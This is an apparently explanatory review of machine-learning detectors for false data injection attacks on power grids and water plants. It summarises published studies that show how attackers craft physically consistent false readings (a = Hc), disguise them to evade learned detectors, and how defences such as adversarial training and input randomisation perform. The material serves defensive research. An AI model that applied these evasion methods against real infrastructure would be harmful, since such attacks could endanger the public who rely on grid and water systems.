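# Can AI-based defences of power grids keep pace with attackers who adapt to them?

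## What do AI-based defences of a power grid do?

A power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers through high-voltage transmission lines, lower-voltage distribution lines and the substations where they meet. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, and each line can carry only so much power before it overheats or its protection disconnects it. Operators in control rooms keep the system within these limits. They rarely see the equipment, so they rely on measurements that arrive over a communications network, and they send commands back over the same network.

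An attacker who gets into that network can alter the measurements or forge the commands. AI-based defences are machine-learning models that look for signs of such tampering and raise an alarm. They are meant to add to the checks that grid operators already apply to the measurements. Researchers have proposed many such models, but few run in working control rooms.

### From the substation to the control room

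The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines operational technology as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The basic unit is a control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a breaker, valve or motor carries out the correction.

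In a substation, sensors measure voltages, currents and power flows and report whether each breaker is open or closed. A small on-site computer, the remote terminal unit, collects these readings and sends them to the control centre by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite. A server there polls the sites at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 seconds and 60 seconds). It stores and displays the readings and raises an alarm when one leaves its permitted range. Engineers call this system supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA.

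Besides the raw readings, operators rely on an energy management system, a set of programs that process those readings. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, describes these programs in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). One program, the state estimator, calculates the voltage at every point of the network. Another, contingency analysis, uses that result to simulate what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. An error in the estimate therefore carries over into the operators' view of which failures the grid could survive.

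The blackout of August 14, 2003 shows what can happen when operators have a wrong picture of the grid, even without an attacker. About 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed inadequate situational awareness among its four groups of causes. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room noticed for more than an hour. The regional coordinator's state estimator was effectively out of use for most of the afternoon, in part because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger to fix a fault and forgot to switch it back on. Meanwhile, power lines were touching overgrown trees and disconnecting. Neighbouring utilities phoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted them because their own out-of-date screens showed nothing wrong.

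Losing these tools is not always so serious. Utilities reported 220 failures of energy management functions to NERC between 2018 and 2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Operators who know that a tool is down can telephone neighbouring operators and check readings by hand, but the Ohio operators did not know. In false data injection, an attacker changes measurements to give operators a wrong picture of the grid without their knowing, as happened by accident in Ohio.

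### State estimation and the ordinary check

Meters are never perfectly accurate, and their readings never agree exactly. State estimation is the calculation that infers the grid's voltages and angles from many noisy measurements. Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, set out its simplest form as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, such as the power flowing along each line, and x is the list of unknowns that describe the state of the grid. In this simple version, the unknowns are phase angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. The difference in phase angle between two points determines how much power flows between them. H is a table of numbers with one row for each measurement and one column for each unknown. Engineers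 derive it from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying H by x gives the readings that perfect meters would show. The last term, e, is the list of measurement errors, which the method assumes to be random, independent and centred on zero.

This linear version, called the DC model, ignores line resistance and assumes that all voltages have their nominal size and that neighbouring angles differ only slightly. The more accurate AC model replaces Hx with a nonlinear function h(x), adds the size of each voltage to the unknowns and is solved by repeated approximation. Much of the research on attacks uses the DC model because it is easier to analyse, so the results may not hold for the AC model.

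There are normally more measurements than unknowns, so no single x fits all of them. The estimator picks the x that makes the total mismatch as small as possible, by minimising

(z − Hx)ᵀ W (z − Hx)

where ᵀ marks a transpose and W is a table of weights that gives accurate meters more influence than inaccurate ones. This is the weighted least-squares method. Its solution, written x̂, is (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, which a computer can work out in one step.

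Engineers also use the estimate to check the data, a routine test called bad-data detection. They subtract the readings that the estimate implies from the actual readings to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ, some of the measurements are probably wrong.

Suppose, for example, that three equally accurate meters measure the power on the same line and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The least-squares estimate is their average, 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1. Their combined size is about 1.4, so an alarm with a threshold of 5 does not go off. If the first meter breaks and reads 130, the estimate rises to 110 and the residuals become 20, −9 and −11. Their combined size is now about 24.5, which sets off the alarm. The check works because the bad reading differs from the good ones, so it fails if someone shifts all three readings by the same amount.

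That gap drew researchers to machine learning. Sayghe and colleagues review statistical tests that engineers have tried adding to the ordinary check, and conclude that these often miss false data that follow the same distribution as past measurements. For example, an attacker who replaces current readings with old ones can defeat several of them. Learned detectors run quickly once trained and can pick up patterns across many measurements that nobody has written down as rules. But a detector that looks at one snapshot at a time still has little evidence that old readings have been substituted, because those readings were genuine when they were taken.

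### Three families of learned detector

A learned detector is a machine-learning model trained to tell attacks or anomalies from normal operation. Designs differ mainly in what they look at.

**Detectors of grid measurements** classify the readings that feed the state estimator, or the estimate itself, as normal or tampered with. Most use supervised learning, in which the designer labels many examples and adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Support vector machines, random forests and neural networks can all be trained this way. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) note in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a task-force report for the engineering association IEEE, that normal data are abundant while labelled attack data are sparse and incomplete. A supervised detector may therefore fail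 on a kind of attack, or a way of running the grid, that was missing from its training set.

**Detectors of network traffic** examine the messages between devices, and can use features such as the type of command, the delay between messages and the number of times a device has had to resend one. Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2024), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, experimented with a detector of this kind that used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its training data came from a laboratory copy of an electrical substation, where devices communicated by Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol for reading and setting values in equipment.

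Older intrusion detection systems check for the signatures of known attacks, and they struggle to detect harmful messages that follow the protocol. A learned model can in principle detect that a valid command has come at an odd time or from an odd place. It can still miss an intruder who changes only a number inside a message and leaves the pattern of traffic unchanged. It can also raise false alarms, because a real fault on the grid can set off a burst of messages that resembles an intrusion. For these reasons, Zografopoulos and colleagues favour models that combine physical and network data and check for mismatches between them, such as a valid command followed by an implausible physical response.

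**Detectors that predict a physical process** learn how the process normally behaves, forecast its next state and raise an alarm when the measured state differs too much from the forecast. They need no examples of attacks. The method applies to generators and substations, but it is easier to follow with a water tank that has a pump to fill it, a valve to drain it and a sensor to report its level.

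The designer records the pump, the valve and the level over a long period of normal operation, then cuts the recording into short windows of, say, twenty readings. The model predicts the reading that follows each window, and training adjusts the model to make the squared difference between predicted and actual readings as small as possible over the whole recording. The model learns that a running pump raises the level, without being given that rule, because predictions that ignore it have larger errors.

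Even a good model makes errors, so the designer runs the trained model on further normal data to see how large its errors usually are, and sets a threshold near the top of that range. In operation, the detector predicts the next readings at every time step, subtracts them from the real ones, squares the differences and adds them up. If the total exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm. Some designs wait until the total has stayed above the threshold for several steps, which filters out brief glitches but delays the response.

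Suppose an intruder freezes the reported level while the pump runs, hoping the tank will overflow. The frozen value is normal on its own, but the model predicts a rise that does not appear in the data, so the error grows. A legitimate change can have the same effect. If maintenance staff fit a stronger pump, the level will rise faster than the model predicts, and the alarms will continue until someone retrains the model.

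An autoencoder is a similar model, but it reconstructs the current readings instead of predicting future ones. As Zografopoulos and colleagues describe it, one half of the model compresses the readings into a shorter code, and the other half reconstructs the readings from that code. Because the designer trains it only on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The defence then compares the reconstruction error, like the prediction error, with a threshold based on the errors seen in training.

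### How to score a detector

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal time windows it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. A detector that scores a new window of data every 5 seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of normal windows, operators will face about 86 false alarms daily. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) says that a particular difficulty of anomaly detection in cybersecurity is the need for very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that trying to achieve both makes models more open to attack.

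### Attacks on the detector itself

Once a defender relies on a model, the model becomes a target. The taxonomy classifies attacks by their timing and purpose. The most important for a grid are evasion, poisoning and model extraction.

In evasion, the attacker alters an attack's data so that a detector already in service classes it as normal. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard mathematical form. The attacker looks for the smallest change r to the original input x₀ for which the detector's output f(x₀ + r) differs from f(x₀). Many methods find r by following the detector's gradient, which shows how its output would respond to a slight change in each input.

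Poisoning means corrupting the data a detector learns from. The attacker inserts or relabels training examples so that the model makes mistakes, either in general or only on inputs containing a mark the attacker chose. Attackers have little opportunity to do this if the detector is trained once in a secure laboratory, but more if it keeps retraining on recent data. An intruder who distorts the readings for long enough may then change what the model classifies as normal.

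In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the detector, records its outputs and uses them to build a copy. The attacker can then practise on the copy without setting off any alarms. This is useful because an input that evades one model has a fair chance of evading another trained for the same task. It is uncertain how easily this would work against a utility. A detector inside a control centre does not show its outputs to outsiders, and Sánchez and colleagues observe that the smart-grid studies using substitute models assume an attacker who already has data much like the real training data.

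The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the method of attack, and researchers sort it into three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

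It is unclear which level of knowledge best describes a real threat to a grid. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require the least knowledge. Sánchez and colleagues consider grey-box knowledge more common in practice and associate white-box knowledge with insiders. Grey-box knowledge seems more realistic for grids, since the equipment changes slowly and an intruder may have months to study it. White-box attacks are still the right stress test, because a defence that survives them does not depend on secrecy. Of the 34 studies that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed, 20 included a white-box attacker, and 10 of those considered no other kind.

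### An opponent who reacts

Most machine learning assumes that the data a model meets in use will resemble its training data. This assumption is fairly safe for a program that forecasts electricity demand, because customers do not try to make the forecast wrong. It is less safe for an attack detector, whose most important inputs come from someone who wants it to fail and may change the attack after seeing what it catches. An adaptive attacker is one who knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Such an attacker will use attacks that differ from those in a stored set, so a 99% detection rate on that set does not show how many of the new attacks the detector would catch.

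However, attackers are limited in what false readings they can send. An attacker altering a photograph can change any pixel, and succeeds if the model errs and people don't notice. Grid measurements, by contrast, depend on one another through physical laws, so changing one reading tends to make it contradict its neighbours. They also change slowly, because heavy rotating machines cannot change speed at once, so a sudden jump attracts attention. Zhang and colleagues therefore require an attack on a grid model to do more than cause a wrong answer. It must also escape bad-data detection and human inspection, obey the physics, be ready before the next round of measurements makes it obsolete, and do some damage to the operation of the grid.

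An attacker who forges network traffic also has to follow the rules of the protocol, or the receiving device may reject the message. A message cannot contain half a command, and its fields have to be consistent with one another. NIST reports that researchers who applied methods from images, where any small numerical change is possible, produced traffic that could not exist.

Zografopoulos and colleagues illustrate the effect of the physical limits by comparing how one attack works on two kinds of model. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, a simple technique that shifts every input by the same small amount in whichever direction most increases the model's error. Stronger shifts quickly raise the success rate against an image classifier, while the picture looks almost unchanged. Against a detector of false grid data, they steadily raise the residual, which crosses the threshold of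 bad-data detection while the success rate is still low. Bad-data detection therefore protects the AI-based detector, at least from an attacker who borrows a method from image recognition and ignores H.

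## How does an attacker get past a learned detector?

Bad-data detection catches attackers who alter readings without regard to the physics of the grid, but it misses those who know the table H, because they can choose false readings that agree with one another. Researchers proposed learned detectors largely to catch these attackers. In experiments, attackers get past learned detectors too, by adjusting the false readings until they pass both checks.

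### False readings that agree with one another

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe an attack that they had first published in 2009. The attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the real measurements z, so the control centre receives z + a. In the DC model, the attacker picks any shift c in the phase angles and sets

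a = Hc

These are exactly the changes that real meters would show if the angles had moved by c. The estimator therefore returns x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as the old one. The attack cannot set off an alarm unless the untouched readings would have set it off anyway. This holds for any threshold and for any size of c.

A grid with three buses shows how this works. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. A line with a reactance of 0.1 joins each pair of buses. Reactance limits how much power a given difference in angle drives along a line. In the DC model, the flow is the difference in angle divided by the reactance. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero, and the unknowns are the angles θ₂ and θ₃. Three meters measure the flows from bus 1 to 2, from bus 1 to 3 and from bus 2 to 3. These flows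 are −10θ₂, −10θ₃ and 10θ₂ − 10θ₃, so the rows of H are (−10, 0), (0, −10) and (10, −10).

An attacker who wants bus 2's angle to look 0.01 radians higher than it is sets c = (0.01, 0). This gives a = (−0.1, 0, 0.1), so the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the first flow reading, leaves the second unchanged and adds 0.1 to the third. Engineers often use units in which 1 stands for 100 megawatts, which makes each change 10 megawatts. The operator would then believe that customers at bus 2 are using 20 megawatts less than they are, and customers at bus 3 10 megawatts more.

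The attack passes because the three flows have to satisfy only one rule, that the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 equals the flow from 1 to 3. The attacker lowers one term of the sum and raises the other by the same amount, so the rule still holds. Lowering only the flow from 1 to 2 by 0.1 would break it. The estimator would spread the mismatch evenly across the three flows, leaving residuals of −0.033, 0.033 and −0.033, with a combined size of about 0.058. If the meters typically err by 0.01, a threshold of 0.02 produces false alarms about 5% of the time, and the combined residual from this cruder attack will almost always exceed it.

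Liu and colleagues proved that if a grid has m measurements and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an attack that passes. In the three-bus grid, any two meters are enough. On a standard test system with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker would need more than 800 meters for this guarantee. But an attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because a change in the angle at one bus affects only the readings around it. In simulations, Liu and colleagues could usually inject a chosen error into one unknown by altering 10 meters.

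In practice, an attacker also has to know the current layout of the grid, which changes whenever crews take equipment out for maintenance or something breaks down. Normally only the control centre knows this layout. The attacker also has to reach the right meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or intercept their readings on the way.

But the attacker does not need perfect knowledge. If the attacker on the three-bus grid wrongly believes that the line from 2 to 3 has a reactance of 0.125, they will add 0.08 to the third flow instead of 0.1. This error leaves a residual of about 0.012, which is below the threshold of 0.02 and will usually pass. Attackers can also exploit this tolerance deliberately by adding errors small enough to pass as meter inaccuracy.

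Real grids follow the AC model, where the attack takes a slightly different form. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives it as a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). The attacker must know the grid's present state as well as its layout, because the effect of the shift c depends on that state.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains why both versions work. The sets of readings that obey the laws of power flow form a surface in the space of all possible readings. The residual measures how far the actual readings lie from that surface. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface does not change this distance, so adjusting the threshold will not help.

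### Why researchers turned to learned detectors

The early remedies were physical. Utilities could protect enough meters to make the attack impossible, or install phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and angles directly and stamp each reading with satellite time. Both require money and labour. A learned detector is only software that a utility can run in the control centre on readings it already collects.

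There was also good reason to expect a learned detector to work. Bad-data detection tests whether the readings agree with one another, but not whether the grid is ever in the state they describe. In the three-bus example, customers at bus 2 may never use 20 megawatts less than usual at that hour, or may never do so while demand at bus 3 rises. A model trained on many past readings can detect that such a state is unusual.

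In *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a typical detector of this kind. They simulated 30,000 sets of 186 readings on a standard 118-bus test system and added attacks of the form a = Hc to half of them. A neural network trained on most of these sets classified 98.9% of the rest correctly and detected 98.6% of the attacks among them. Bad-data detection would have missed these attacks, so the network was an improvement against an attacker unaware of it.

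Xiao and Weng argue that an autoencoder can miss the same attacks as the ordinary check if it learns only how the readings in one snapshot fit together. Its reconstruction error, like the ordinary check, then measures how far a snapshot is from the surface formed by consistent readings. To catch an attack that moves along this surface, a detector must also learn something else, such as which states are common or how they follow one another in time.

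### Passing two checks at once

Once the defender adds a learned detector, the attacker has a second test to pass. The attacker begins with false data a = Hc that would have the desired effect, and looks for a further change v that disguises it. If D is the detector's score for how suspicious a set of readings is, and δ is the score at which it raises an alarm, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖v‖

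subject to

- D(z + a + v) < δ, so the learned detector classes the readings as normal;
- a + v = Hc′ for some c′, so the residual of the ordinary check does not change;
- aᵢ + vᵢ = 0 for every meter i that the attacker cannot reach.

Minimising the size of v keeps the final attack close to the intended one. In the AC model, the second condition becomes a limit on the residual, since the attacker rarely gets an exact match. Chen and colleagues trace how researchers arrived at this form. Some studies produced false data that evaded only the neural network. Others added the ordinary check as a constraint, and a third group kept v small to preserve the original attack's effect.

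Li and colleagues search for v in small steps. Each step follows the detector's gradient, and a correction then removes any part of the change that would break the second condition. The image-recognition method lacked this correction, so its changes could trigger bad-data detection.

In the three-bus grid, the attacker's options depend on which meters they control. The readings that pass the ordinary check form a plane in three dimensions, and the detector classes part of that plane as normal. An attacker who controls all three meters can move anywhere on the plane to reach the normal region. If they control only the meters on lines 1-2 and 2-3, they can only scale (−0.1, 0, 0.1) up or down, which keeps them on a single line, so they can disguise the attack only by making it weaker. On a large grid, the attacker has many more directions to try.

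Li and colleagues ran this search against their own detector. They assumed the attacker knew H and every detail of the neural network, and could alter 75, 80, 85 or 90 of the 186 readings. The detection rate fell from 98.6% to between 0.9% and 18.9%.

The correction v that disguised the attack was large, though, ranging from about half the size of the total false data to almost all of it. This matters little to an attacker who only wants to inject large errors, because the total stayed large. But if the attacker wants one particular error, for example to shift the price of electricity at one location, the false data that get through may be very different from what the attacker intended.

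### Attackers who know the detector

Substations contain protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current rises above a set level. An attacker who forges high current readings can make a relay disconnect a healthy line. *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector for such forgeries on a simulated power plant and its transmission lines. The detector was an autoencoder that examined 240 current readings at a time. It caught every simple forgery and raised no false alarms.

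They then assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the autoencoder, such as a disgruntled employee or a contractor who had helped to install it. This attacker looks for current readings x that minimise

‖g(f(x)) − x‖² + h(x)

where f and g are the compressing and reconstructing halves of the autoencoder. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the highest current in x is enough to trip the relay, so the search cannot disguise the attack by making it harmless. The resulting forgeries evaded the detector 100% of the time.

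The attacker needed a realistic starting point. The search failed when it began from scaled-up normal readings, but succeeded when it began from a simulated electrical fault, even though the simulated system was much smaller and had a different generator, voltage and layout. The attacker therefore had to know what a fault looks like, but not the details of the target substation. Forgeries also had to run smoothly from one window of readings to the next. When Khaw and colleagues made each window separately, jumps at the joins could reveal the attack, so they adjusted overlapping windows together.

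Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks*, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The detectors they tested included graph neural networks, which combine the readings at each bus with those of its neighbours and so account for the grid's layout. They ran the tests on standard systems of 14, 39 and 118 buses, using demand data from Texas and many variations in layout. The baseline attacks were simple, such as replaying earlier readings or changing readings by up to 5%.

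Attackers who knew the detector, the layout and the data reduced detection rates by 5 to 26% more than the simple attacks did. Those who did not know the layout practised on substitute grids with realistic connections, and still reduced detection rates by 3 to 13% more than the simple attacks did. Attacks on the best-connected buses reduced detection rates by 3 to 11% more than attacks on random ones.

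### Hiding an attack on a water plant

Water plants provide some of the most detailed evidence, because researchers can experiment on real equipment. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studied attackers who manipulate pumps and valves and then falsify sensor readings to hide the effects. The data came from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a working test plant in Singapore with 82 relevant sensors. The detector was an autoencoder with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. When the attacks were not disguised, it flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in the simulated network and 68% in WADI.

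Erba and colleagues compared three ways to disguise an attack. A replay attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. A white-box attacker has a full copy of the detector and repeatedly adjusts the reading with the largest reconstruction error. A black-box attacker, who knows only that the detector uses deep learning, records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and uses that autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into similar ones that look normal. The table gives the share of attacked time steps that the detector still flagged.

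| Plant and sensors under the attacker's control | No disguise | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, all sensors | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Simulated network, sensors on one controller | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all sensors | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, sensors on one controller | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old sensor readings requires no knowledge of the detector and works best when the attacker controls every sensor. With partial control, it becomes unreliable because the old readings no longer match the real ones from the other sensors. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replaying only some of the sensors' readings made the detector flag more of the attack than it did without replay, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. The effect depends on which sensors the attacker controls, since replaying the readings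 from a single controller did help the attacker evade detection on the same network.

The other two methods worked better with partial control. The white-box attacker needed to control only four of WADI's 82 sensors to reduce detection to 12%. The black-box attacker in the table could read all the traffic, even when it could change only one controller's readings. With access to that controller alone, this attacker still reduced detection to 39% in the simulated network and 45% in WADI.

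Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the WADI plant. They manipulated the equipment in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they repeated the manipulations with white-box or black-box disguises, this time controlling all the sensors, it caught none.

### An attack built from recorded data

Most of these attackers had help that an outsider would lack, such as a copy of the detector, the grid's measurement matrix H, or control of nearly every sensor. Researchers have recently tried to design attacks that don't need this help. Xiao and Weng show how an attacker could use past measurements to learn the surface on which valid readings lie, knowing only the general form of the AC power flow equations.

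An attacker cannot rely on an ordinary autoencoder to generate false readings, because it may reproduce every genuine reading perfectly and still generate impossible ones. Xiao and Weng give the example of a system whose valid readings are all squares, such as 4 or 9. An autoencoder that takes the cube root of a reading and then cubes the result reproduces every square exactly. But an attacker who lowers the cube root below zero gets a negative number, which is not a square. Xiao and Weng therefore build the form of the power-flow equations into the model.

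Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated a 300-bus grid using a year of hourly demand data, ending in July 2026, from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. Only 87 of the buses had sensors. The attacker controlled the sensors at 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of these buses, and did not know the grid's layout or anything about the detectors.

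The attacker uses past readings from the captured sensors to estimate how power flows respond to changes in voltage and angle, and uses these estimates in place of H. The attacker then trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces false readings, and the critic learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. The training also penalises the generator for changes that conflict with the estimated responses.

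Islam and colleagues tested the attack on ten learned detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. It evaded them 84% of the time on average, even though they had been trained on labelled examples of the same attack. Three of the detectors were "physics-informed", meaning that they received extra inputs showing how far the readings departed from the AC equations. The best of these three still missed 74% of the attacks. Two versions of the ordinary check missed 83% and 86%.

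The test covered only one grid and one year of demand, and the layout of the grid never changed, so the attacker's estimates did not go out of date. It also used a 5% false-alarm rate, which would mean 864 false alarms a day at one decision every 5 seconds. A control room would need a lower rate, which would let more attacks through.

### What limits the attacker

Controlling only some of the sensors can seriously hinder an attacker. Islam and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that replaces readings with realistic artificial ones. With control of every sensor, it passed one version of the ordinary check 96% of the time, but with partial control it never passed, because the artificial readings contradicted the genuine ones. Partial replay fails for the same reason. But an attacker who adjusts the false readings to fit their neighbours can succeed with far fewer sensors. The attack that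 Islam and colleagues designed had an evasion rate of 82% with control of only 9 of the 87 sensor sites.

Access is an even weaker barrier inside a substation. Khaw and colleagues note that relays have to act quickly, so their detectors rely on a few local readings. An attacker who controls those readings controls everything the detector can examine. The attacker still has to get the forged messages to the right device and past any system that monitors network traffic.

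Time also limits attackers, especially those who search during the attack instead of training a model beforehand. Control centres typically collect readings every 2 to 4 seconds, and phasor measurement units report 10 to 60 times a second, so a search through many versions of an attack may not finish before the next reading arrives. In the water experiments, the white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average for WADI, which reports every second. The black-box attacker, which trained its model in advance, needed only about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings.

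An outsider has little chance to practise on the real detector because a query may set off an alarm. Erba and colleagues therefore allowed their black-box attacker no queries. Islam and colleagues found that practising on a substitute detector is unreliable. An attack prepared this way evaded a basic graph-based detector 90% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the same type of detector also received the physics-informed inputs. Their own attack avoids this problem because it imitates normal readings instead of targeting a particular detector.

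The hardest constraint for an attacker to escape may be that the attack has to do damage. In two of the attacks that Islam and colleagues tested, the errors in demand at individual buses added up to more than the total demand on the grid. The detectors caught nearly all of one and most of the other. A stealthier attack produced errors of about 22% of total demand, or 4.1 gigawatts, but most of these cancelled out across the grid, so the total was wrong by only about 15 megawatts in either direction. The operator would have nearly the right total but put much of the demand in the wrong places. This could lead to an overloaded line, but Islam and colleagues did not simulate the operator's response, so the damage is unknown. Liu and colleagues had already suggested that experienced staff might notice something odd in such data.

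This trade-off applies when the false readings themselves cause the harm, for example by misleading an operator or tripping a relay. It is weaker in the water experiments, where the attacker did the damage by manipulating pumps and valves and used false readings only to hide it. The attacker could then make the readings look as normal as possible without reducing the harm, but first had to gain control of the equipment as well as the sensors.

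## Do fixed defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most of the detectors in these experiments had no protection against disguised attacks. Researchers have since tried to harden them. The simplest approach is to harden a detector once, before it goes into service, and then leave it unchanged. A utility could train it on disguised attacks, add randomness to its inputs, clean them, or combine several models.

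Each of these methods has improved detection in at least one experiment, but the size of the improvement depends on the attack used in the test. A disguise prepared for the original detector may fail against the hardened one simply because the detector has changed, so the tester has to design a new attack to rule this out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the designers have completely specified the defence, so the attack has to change if the defence does. It is restricted only by the threat model, meaning the agreed limits on the attacker's access and abilities.

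### Training on disguised attacks

In adversarial training, the designer trains the detector on attacks already altered to evade it. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, give the usual objective:

min over h of E[ max over δ in S of L(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here h is the detector, x is a set of readings and y is the correct label. The loss L is large when the detector is wrong, S is the set of changes δ that the attacker can make, and E is the average over the training data. In the inner step, the designer searches S for the change that increases L most. In the outer step, the designer adjusts the detector to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. The designer alternates the two steps, then freezes the detector.

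Li and colleagues applied this to their 118-bus detector. For each batch of training data, they disguised attacks to evade the current version of the network, labelled them as false and trained the network on them. They then ran their white-box search against the retrained network, so the attacker knew the defence. Without this training, the detection rate was 0.9–18.9%. It rose to 43–69% when the attacker controlled 80, 85 or 90 meters, but only to 6–15% with 75 meters.

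The training reduced the detector's overall accuracy on undisguised data from 98.9% to 96.5% and took about 650 seconds instead of 10. As a side effect, the disguises that still worked were larger, and the total false data usually grew too, reaching about eight times its previous size in one of the 90-meter tests.

Hoque and colleagues found a similar partial recovery with a random forest that combined network traffic and physical measurements. It sorted half-second windows into normal operation and five kinds of attack. They scored it by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1. The detector scored 0.96 on untouched data. The attackers could shift each input by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

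| Attack | Original detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Changes designed on a substitute model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Changes designed by querying the detector | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The same, altering network data as well | 0.34 | 0.55 |

A tester who tried only the first two attacks would think that adversarial training had almost solved the problem.

Adversarial training protects only against changes in S, and only if the search during training finds the dangerous ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many designers had combined adversarial training with a defence of their own and got a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have produced. The attacks these designers used in training were too weak to find evasions reliably, so their models never learned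 to resist stronger attacks.

### Adding randomness to the input

An attacker who follows a detector's gradient needs to know exactly what the detector will receive. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by adding zeros before and after the list of readings, split at random each time. If there are m readings and the padded list has P entries, the readings can start at P − m + 1 positions. The network learns to recognise attacks at all of them. A disguise that works at only one position should fail at the others, so the expected detection rate is

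1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

With 186 readings and 10 zeros there are 11 positions, so the formula gives about 91%. The measured rates rose sharply with the first one or two zeros and then more slowly. They did not follow the formula closely, because some disguises worked at several positions. On undisguised data, accuracy settled at about 96% and the detection rate at about 95%, both roughly three points lower than without padding.

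The attacker in this test knew the network but prepared each disguise for a single position. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker could instead prepare one disguise for many positions and eventually get through, though this would take more work and weaken the attack. They did not test this, but Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard tool for doing it. The attacker draws several random versions of the defence, averages their gradients and follows the average. This defence has only 11 positions, so the attacker could include all of them.

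In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to several combinations of padding per sample and tested it on systems of 14 to 300 buses. They report a negligible loss of accuracy. However, their attacks were three kinds of added noise, none designed with the padding in mind, so the results are little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

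In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the readings, adds different random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the detector's answers. If an attacker's disguise works only for one exact set of readings, the detector should still flag most of the copies. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, smoothing raised macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.80 against the attacker who queried the detector, about as much as adversarial training did. But with smoothing, the detector wrongly flagged 9.1% of normal windows. At two windows a second, that is about 655 false alarms an hour, far too many for a control room.

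### Cleaning the input

If a disguise consists of small, unnatural changes, an autoencoder trained to restore altered inputs to their original form might be able to remove them before the data reaches the detector. *ADVIS-G* (Acharya, Al Sardy and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a detector of intrusions in DNP3, a protocol that utilities use to communicate with substations. The detector converts each session of messages into an image and classifies it with a neural network, which achieved a macro-F1 above 0.96.

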